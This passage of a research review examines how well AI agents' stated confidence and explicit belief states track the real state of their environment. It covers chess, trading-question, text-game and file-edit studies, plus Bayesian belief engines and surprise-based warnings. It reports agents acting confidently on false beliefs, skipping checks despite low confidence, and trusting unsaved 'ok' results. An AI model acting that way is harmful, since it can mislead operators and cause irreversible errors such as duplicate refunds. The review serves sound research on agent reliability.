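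The agent's confidence might be higher in successful runs because the task is easy, because the run is near its end, or because this attempt is going well. The study separates these three reasons to find out what the agent had learned. Comparing attempts at the same task removes the effect of difficulty, and comparing them at the same step also removes the effect of depth (how far the run has progressed). The table gives AUROC values for ALFWorld's simulated household tasks before training and after each of four versions of training.

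| Comparison | Steps | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps pooled | first three | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Between tasks only | first three | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Attempts at the same task | first three | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Same task and same step | all | 0.63 | 0.61–0.69 |

The step-number baseline beat the untrained agent's confidence over whole runs but was no better than guessing over the first three steps, which is another reason to use only those steps. Training improved the pooled figure and, less clearly, the agent's ranking of tasks. It did not detectably help the agent tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

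Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. The agent's average confidence also fell, from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16, and only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful runs. Much of the improvement therefore came from lowering confidence to reflect how often runs fail.

A false belief typically belongs to one attempt. If an edit tool saves the change in five attempts and silently fails in the sixth, an agent that has only learned to rank tasks will state the same confidence in all six, because the task is the same. For false beliefs, the most important comparison is therefore between attempts at the same task, which training left unchanged. In TextWorld, a set of text adventures, this comparison did improve over the first three steps. However, a control version rewarded only for writing the number in the right format did about as well, so the improvement may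 have nothing to do with calibration.

The study also compared stated confidence with token entropy, using recorded runs and a separate round of training. Its result for the untrained model was the opposite of what Li and colleagues found at the end of research runs.

| Score | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Token entropy, untrained | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
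| Stated confidence, trained | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Token entropy, trained | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

Before training, token entropy predicted success better than stated confidence in all three environments: ALFWorld, TextWorld and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The small model often failed to write a number, which the scoring treated as a confidence of 0.5. Even at the ALFWorld and TextWorld steps where it did write one, stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.61 and 0.62, respectively. A formula based on the step number and output length did better than either token entropy or stated confidence, with AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.86.

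Training made the model's token probabilities much more concentrated, and in TextWorld and WebShop they became most concentrated at steps of failing runs. An agent can therefore learn to state a useful confidence number while its token probabilities become misleading. WebShop had only about twenty successful steps, so the values for it are uncertain.

### When the answer is the product

The best results for stated confidence come from question answering, where the agent's only product is an answer. At the end of a BrowseComp run, the transcript contains the answer, the clues it had to satisfy and the pages the agent read. If the agent never confirmed that its candidate had been an ambassador, the transcript shows that gap. An AUROC of 0.85 suggests that large models can use this evidence well when they state their final confidence.

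The invoice agent edits a file on disk, and the file's new contents appear in the transcript only if the agent reads them back. If it doesn't, its final stated confidence would be the same whether or not the tool had saved the edit.

Stated confidence can still be informative when an agent changes files, as long as the results of those changes appear in the transcript. On TerminalBench, its AUROC at the end of the run was between 0.79 and 0.87, about as high as in web research. A command-line agent often sees the effects of its work because it can run the program it has changed and read the output.

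*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares the confidence that four models stated after running three kinds of agent task. The AUROC was 0.85 to 0.94 on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, and 0.70 to 0.83 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. On AppWorld, "where a failed rollout looks clean", it ranged from 0.58 to 0.83 and averaged 0.72. A method that also used retrieved past experience reached 0.86 on AppWorld, which fits the idea that the missing information lay outside the run.

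Pakhomov and colleagues found no false success messages in their unaltered AppWorld runs, so AppWorld is not a test of such messages. Its clean-looking failures more likely come from actions the agent left out or applied to the wrong item. The transcript may still contain signs of these mistakes, so the low values do not show how stated confidence responds to a hidden divergence.

Like token scores, stated confidence can have a good overall AUROC and still fail completely on one kind of error. For example, it could reach an AUROC of 0.85 while doing no better than guessing on a fifth of the failed runs.

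Li and colleagues recommend using the final stated confidence to decide whether to start again. In their experiments, one agent restarted when its final confidence was low, knowing that its previous answer was probably wrong. It answered more questions correctly than an agent that paused to replan whenever its confidence dropped during the run, and it took about the same number of steps. Restarting is safe in web research because searching changes nothing, but a customer-service agent that restarted after issuing a refund could issue it twice unless it first checked the database.

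## Asking the agent for its belief about the world separately from its action

An agent that estimates a 70% chance that its run will succeed may be unsure about the customer's request, the refund policy or the state of the database. Asking how likely it is that the database already contains the refund limits the question to the environment state, and a researcher can check the answer against the database. The agent's next action is also evidence of its belief, because an agent that thinks the refund is probably missing should check the database before it tells the customer anything.

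### A hidden piece on a chessboard

Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, used a chess variant in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's Regent. The king is the Regent at first. From their fourth turn, players can secretly make any of their other pieces the Regent, and fifteen moves later they can do so again. The opponent sees only the ordinary moves, but the game software records where both Regents are.

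On every turn, the model returned a single response containing its move and a short list of squares where the opposing Regent might be. Each square had a probability, with a remainder for all other pieces. The opponent was a fixed program of moderate strength.

Whenever the model captured a piece, Joshi looked up the probability it had just given to the Regent being on that square and checked whether the piece was the Regent. In the first batch of games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 22 captures at a stated probability of 0.5 or more, and none was the Regent. In a second batch, 1 of 40 was. Over all 80 games, 1 of these 62 captures was correct, whereas at least 31 would be expected if the probabilities were calibrated.

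Joshi also tested four other configurations on smaller samples:

| Model | Output limit (tokens) | Confident captures that hit the Regent | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4,096 | 1 of 62 | 2% | 0–9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 4,096 | 2 of 14 | 14% | 4–40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4,096 | 7 of 24 | 29% | 15–49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16,384 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17–69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4,096 | 4 of 8 | 50% | 22–79% |

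Most differences between rows are too uncertain to interpret. The two Gemini 3 Flash rows also differ by 11 points, although only the output limit changed, so the table is weak evidence that stronger models have better beliefs.

### How the captures were selected

Captures are an unrepresentative sample of the model's beliefs. Capturing the Regent ends the game, so a game can contribute many wrong captures but at most one right one. The opposing program also transfers royal status to another piece, usually a well-defended one, when its Regent comes under attack, so the pieces the model can capture are seldom the Regent.

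This selection would not affect the calibration of a perfect reader of the transcript who also knew the opponent's habits. Such a reader would give exposed pieces a low probability, and it would stay calibrated on captures because it bases both its probabilities and its moves on the same transcript. But a model that is calibrated only on average could appear badly calibrated on captures. Suppose that in each of 100 positions it gives a probability of 0.5 to the square it rates most likely to hold the Regent. In 50 of them the piece there is well defended and is the Regent 45 times. In the other 50 the piece is exposed and is the Regent 5 times. The model is right half the time overall, but if it captures only the exposed pieces, it is right in 10% of its captures.

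To avoid this problem, Joshi also scored every square that the model named, on every turn after the Regent could have changed, and compared the model with a baseline that gives each remaining enemy piece the same probability. With ten pieces left, naming a wrong square with probability 0.8 adds 0.64 to the model's Brier score, while the same square adds 0.01 to the baseline's. The model's score was worse than the baseline's by 0.059 in the first batch and 0.070 in the second. Its beliefs were thus poor in general, not just at captures, although the gap at captures was larger (0.145 against 0.020).

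The model could hardly have found the Regent. Once the rules no longer determined the answer, none of the predictors Joshi tried, including a tracker built by hand for this game, did reliably better than assigning equal probabilities. The divergence was therefore largely hidden, and the model's mistake was to be certain instead of spreading the probability over many pieces.

The moves also had little to do with the stated beliefs. In 91 captures, the model had named at least two candidate squares. It captured on one of those squares only 24 times (26%), about as often as if beliefs and captures had been matched at random (29%). Many of the 62 confident captures may therefore have been ordinary chess moves and not attempts to capture the Regent. In one game, the model assigned 70% and 20% to two squares and nothing to a third, then captured a piece on the third for tactical reasons. That piece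 was the Regent, so the model won, and a benchmark that grades only results would count the game as a success.

### The same question in a rebuilt experiment

The result depends on the model and on how one asks for the belief. A follow-up, *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (Joshi, 2026), first repeated the original set-up on 100 new games. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite again did 0.053 worse than equal probabilities. The follow-up then tested a rebuilt version that asked for the move and the belief in separate calls, gave the model a reasoning phase and changed four other details. On the same day and with the same model, the deficit shrank to 0.010, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. All six details changed together, so it is unclear which mattered.

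In a larger run of the rebuilt experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still did worse than the baseline, by 0.024, but Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 did slightly better, by 0.007 to 0.014. The figure of 1 in 62 therefore describes one inexpensive model in one set-up and shouldn't be quoted as a rate for language-model agents in general.

The newer models hedged more. Gemini 3.7 Flash named more than eight candidates per turn, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite named between four and five. When the Regent was open to capture, the newer models gave its square a probability of 0.5 or more in only 16% to 22% of cases. When Gemini 3.7 Flash did so, it took the winning capture in 122 of 133 cases.

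Joshi could identify each false belief because the game software recorded the correct answer. An operator without such a record sees only the agent's stated probabilities and can use them, at best, to tell which beliefs are doubtful, not which are false.

### How much a stated belief varies

Stated beliefs are also noisy. While developing the rebuilt experiment, Joshi gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the full list of enemy pieces and asked for a probability for each. Changing the order of the list moved an average of 18% of the probability from some pieces to others. When the model had to write the list itself, only 25% of its answers were valid. The invalid ones mostly named captured pieces or left out live ones. The short list with a remainder was valid 90% of the time, so Joshi kept it, even though it lets the model choose which of its beliefs are scored.

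*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) tested locally run models by asking for a probability before and after they read a sentence that should have changed it. The probability stayed the same for 16% to 29% of these sentences, and two answers to the same prompt differed by 8 to 10 percentage points on average. A drop from 0.90 to 0.82 in an agent's stated probability that a file was saved could therefore be noise.

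*Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* found that in a card game with hidden hands, Llama-3.1-70B gave weak hands a 17% probability when the correct figure was 66%, an error too large to be noise. Its updates were three to six times too large and had almost no correlation (0.06) with the updates the evidence justified. An agent like that would shift its belief about as much after an uninformative "ok" as after reading the file.

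### Committing to an answer without believing it

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) found the opposite mismatch, in which agents acted despite stating uncertain beliefs. Twelve models were asked 40 questions about whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss. They could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline because nobody can know. The search tool could not return any information about the future, so declining was the right choice by Aggarwal's standard.

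The models answered 6.5% of the time when given only the question, 14.8% when also given the current price and an earlier one, and 54.0% when given a full panel of market indicators. But the average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% grew only from 4.7 to 7.7 points.

Aggarwal describes this as confident action without information, but the definition of commitment is broad. A model that tells the client "53%" counts as having committed, although it has arguably told the truth. When Aggarwal counted only answers at least 15 points from 50%, the rate with the full panel was 7.5%, so most of the increase came from hedged answers. Still, the choice to answer changed much more than the stated belief.

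A second experiment varied the panel's contents. With a sparse panel, the models answered in 24.5% of cases. A full panel raised this to 37.6%, and a full panel in which every number was invented raised it to 36.8%. The models differed widely. Three Claude models accounted for most of the effect, four other models never answered, and three answered nearly every time.

The models could evidently recognise the problem when asked. When instructed to classify the question before acting, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time and then answered in only 0.4% of those cases. The instruction reduced the overall rate of answering from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%. Sethi and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they made a model state, before answering, whether a retrieval had worked. Asking for a belief first can therefore change the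 action, which is useful to an operator but a problem for a researcher who wants to measure what the agent would have done without being asked.

These questions concern future prices, so there is no present environment state for the models to be wrong about, and the experiment cannot reveal a divergence. It does show that an agent's belief can be hard to infer from its behaviour. The agent's words may imply an even chance while its choice to answer implies that it knows something.

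*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) describes models that skipped an available search tool despite low confidence in their answer, and models that bet against their own stated confidence. By contrast, Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found a close link between confidence and action. Four models without a reasoning phase answered a question, stated their confidence and then decided whether to give the answer to a user. Stated confidence predicted that decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while calibrated token log-probabilities did the reverse. The tasks differ, so the findings need not conflict. But if stated confidence mostly reflects an agent's willingness to act, it would not help an operator decide whether to let the agent proceed.

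### Writing the belief down

If agents act on something other than the beliefs they state, one remedy is to make them act on a written belief. In an early test in 2023, Huao Li and colleagues gave cooperating GPT-4 agents a written belief state, and the agents' invalid actions fell by 50.7%. An invalid action is one that the environment rejects, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents took valid actions based on false beliefs.

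*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent into two models. After each observation, a belief model rewrites a list of claims about the environment and gives each claim one of seven labels, from "confirmed" through "possible" to "unknown". A policy model then receives the goal, the list and the latest observation, but not the earlier history, and chooses an action. The belief model is not allowed to write plans, so the list describes only the state of the world.

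In one example from a text-based cooking game, the list contains a south exit marked "possible". The policy opens a door, the game describes the opening, and the belief model changes the exit's label to "confirmed". The location of the cookbook stays "unknown" because the observation contains nothing about it.

Reinforcement learning trains both models together. The policy earns a reward for completing the task, and the belief model also earns one for keeping its list up to date:

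tracking reward = new facts added ÷ (new facts added + new facts missed) × (1 − outdated claims ÷ all claims)

If the belief model adds three of four new facts and one of its ten claims is outdated, the reward is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. A further reward depends on whether the claims are true, which another language model judges against the actual state of the game.

On three kinds of text game, the agent with a written belief completed 72.8% of tasks when built on Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained to act directly from the full history. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 79.3% and 74.0%, although the agent with a written belief did worse on the cooking games (69.0% against 75.5%). The labels contributed to the gain, since the two agents' averages fell to 68.3% and 65.3%, respectively, when the belief model could use only "confirmed" and "unknown".

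The calibration of the labels is harder to assess. Claims that the belief model marked "confirmed" were true at least 95% of the time. Over a run, its Brier score fell from 0.40 to 0.28, which is still worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would score, although Singh and colleagues describe it as better than chance. Part of the problem is that converting the labels to numbers treats "unknown" as a probability of zero, although more than half of the claims with that label were true.

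An explicit list of beliefs should help most when an error is visible, such as when a later observation contradicts a claim on the list. It helps less when a tool returns "ok" for an edit it didn't save, because the belief model was trained on text games that describe their own state truthfully. The instructions define "confirmed" as directly observed in the current turn, so a belief model that treats the "ok" as an observation of the file would mark the unsaved edit "confirmed".

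### A belief calculated outside the model

Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, take the belief away from the language model altogether. A separate program holds a probability for every possible state, updates it by Bayes' rule after each step, and shows the language model only the result. The designer must supply two sets of probabilities. T gives the chance that an action *a* turns state *s* into state *s′*, and Z gives the chance of an observation *o* in each state. Each update has two steps, where *b* is the belief before the action:

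prediction(s′) = sum over s of T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

new belief(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) × prediction(s′) ÷ P(o)

P(o) is the total probability of the observation, which is the sum of Z × prediction over all states.

For the invoice example, suppose that the edit tool saves 90% of edits but always returns "ok", and that a separate reading tool returns the file's true contents 98% of the time and otherwise the wrong version of the line. The program would then calculate:

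| Step | Corrected line in file | Old line in file | Probability of the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0 | 1 | |
| Prediction after the edit call | 0.90 | 0.10 | |
| Tool returns "ok" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Reading returns the corrected line | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.88 |
| Reading returns the old line | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.12 |

The last two rows are alternatives. Without the prediction step, the program would stay certain that the file contains the old line, even after reading the corrected one. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that they mistakenly left this step out of an earlier version of their algorithm.

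They compared the engine with six alternatives, including an agent that describes its beliefs in ordinary language. They used a simulated cyberattack and the Tiger problem, in which an agent hears unreliable clues about which of two doors hides a tiger and must choose a door. They report that the engine improved task results, the calibration of beliefs and the consistency of decisions in both tests.

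The engine would handle the unsaved edit better than a written list in one respect, because it would keep the 10% doubt after the "ok". It updates only on actions and observations, so the agent's own sentence "Fixed the bug" cannot remove that doubt. This avoids the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe.

However, the designer has to know the tool's failure rate. If T gives every edit a 100% chance of success, the program will assign probability 1 to this edit having succeeded. Someone must also list all possible states in advance, which is feasible for two doors but not for a large software project. Even with the failure rate and a full list of states, the program cannot determine from an "ok" which edits failed.

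### Asking about one expected fact

A less ambitious method is to ask the model a yes-or-no question about the expected result of each step in a plan, which doesn't require a complete list of states. For example, after a robot tries to put a cup in a sink, one can ask the model, "Is the cup in the sink?" A 2024 robot-planning study used the probability that the model gave to "yes" in answer to such a question.

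Asking the agent for its belief resembles P(True), but the question concerns one fact instead of the success of the whole run, so a low value points to something the agent can check. In the Gemini CLI incident, the question would have been whether the new folder existed. If the command to create the folder had returned an error, the question might have drawn the model's attention to the error before it moved any files.

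If the model sees only the transcript when asked for its belief, it can find only differences between its belief and the world that the transcript shows. If it also sees a new photograph of the sink or a new listing of the folder, its answer can reveal a difference that was hidden until then. For files and databases, an ordinary program can often make this comparison instead.

### Surprise at an observation

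A surprising observation can also warn that an agent's belief is wrong, as the last column of the table above suggests. If the belief is wrong, the environment will sooner or later return something that the belief made improbable. The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability. In the example, the old line has a surprise of −log₂ 0.12, or 3.1 bits, and the corrected line only 0.2 bits.

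A language model can supply such probabilities without a separate engine. It assigns a probability to each token of a tool's output, as it does to its own tokens, so software can compute the surprise as the output arrives. The warning would not depend on the agent noticing anything, which makes it attractive for visible divergences, such as a database record that contradicts what the agent has just told a customer. Mao's planned confidence score works on a similar principle. Neither method can detect the false "ok", which has a surprise of zero in the example because the tool returns it every time.

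High surprise can also have a harmless cause. A random six-digit ticket number adds 19.9 bits of surprise, far more than the 3.1 bits from finding the old line. Predicting only the kind of result, as Mao proposes, could reduce this problem. So could asking the agent before each call what it expects to see, then comparing only that part of the output. The agent's prediction would have to be specific, because "the file will contain some code" would be correct whether or not the agent's belief about the file was true.

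Surprise is a less reliable signal when the model's forecast is inaccurate, and Oh and colleagues found that models forecast customers' messages inaccurately. Surprise can also be low because the agent was already unsure. If an agent gives the old line a 50% chance of still being there after an edit, seeing that line produces only about one bit of surprise, even though the edit has failed.

### Choosing a fresh observation

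Hidden divergences don't change any of these scores until the agent gets new information from the environment, so an explicit belief is most useful for deciding what to check. That choice depends on how much time acting on a false claim would waste, as well as how likely the claim is to be false. Suppose an agent gives three claims probabilities of 0.90, 0.97 and 0.80, and acting on them if they are false would waste 50, 200 and 5 minutes respectively. The expected losses are 5, 6 and 1 minutes. If all checks take equally long, the agent should start with the second claim, even though it is the most certain.

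It is safer for the surrounding software to require a check when the agent's stated probability is low than to let the agent decide, because *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* found that some models did not search even when their confidence was low. The software can also require a check before any action that is hard to undo, whatever probability the agent states. Otherwise, a false belief with a stated probability of 0.99 would never be checked.

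The new observation must be able to differ depending on whether the edit was saved. Calling the same edit tool again and receiving another "ok" adds nothing. A reading tool that shows a cached copy adds little. If it returned the corrected line after every successful edit and after 80% of the failed ones, seeing that line would raise the probability that the edit was saved only from 0.90 to 0.90 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.92.
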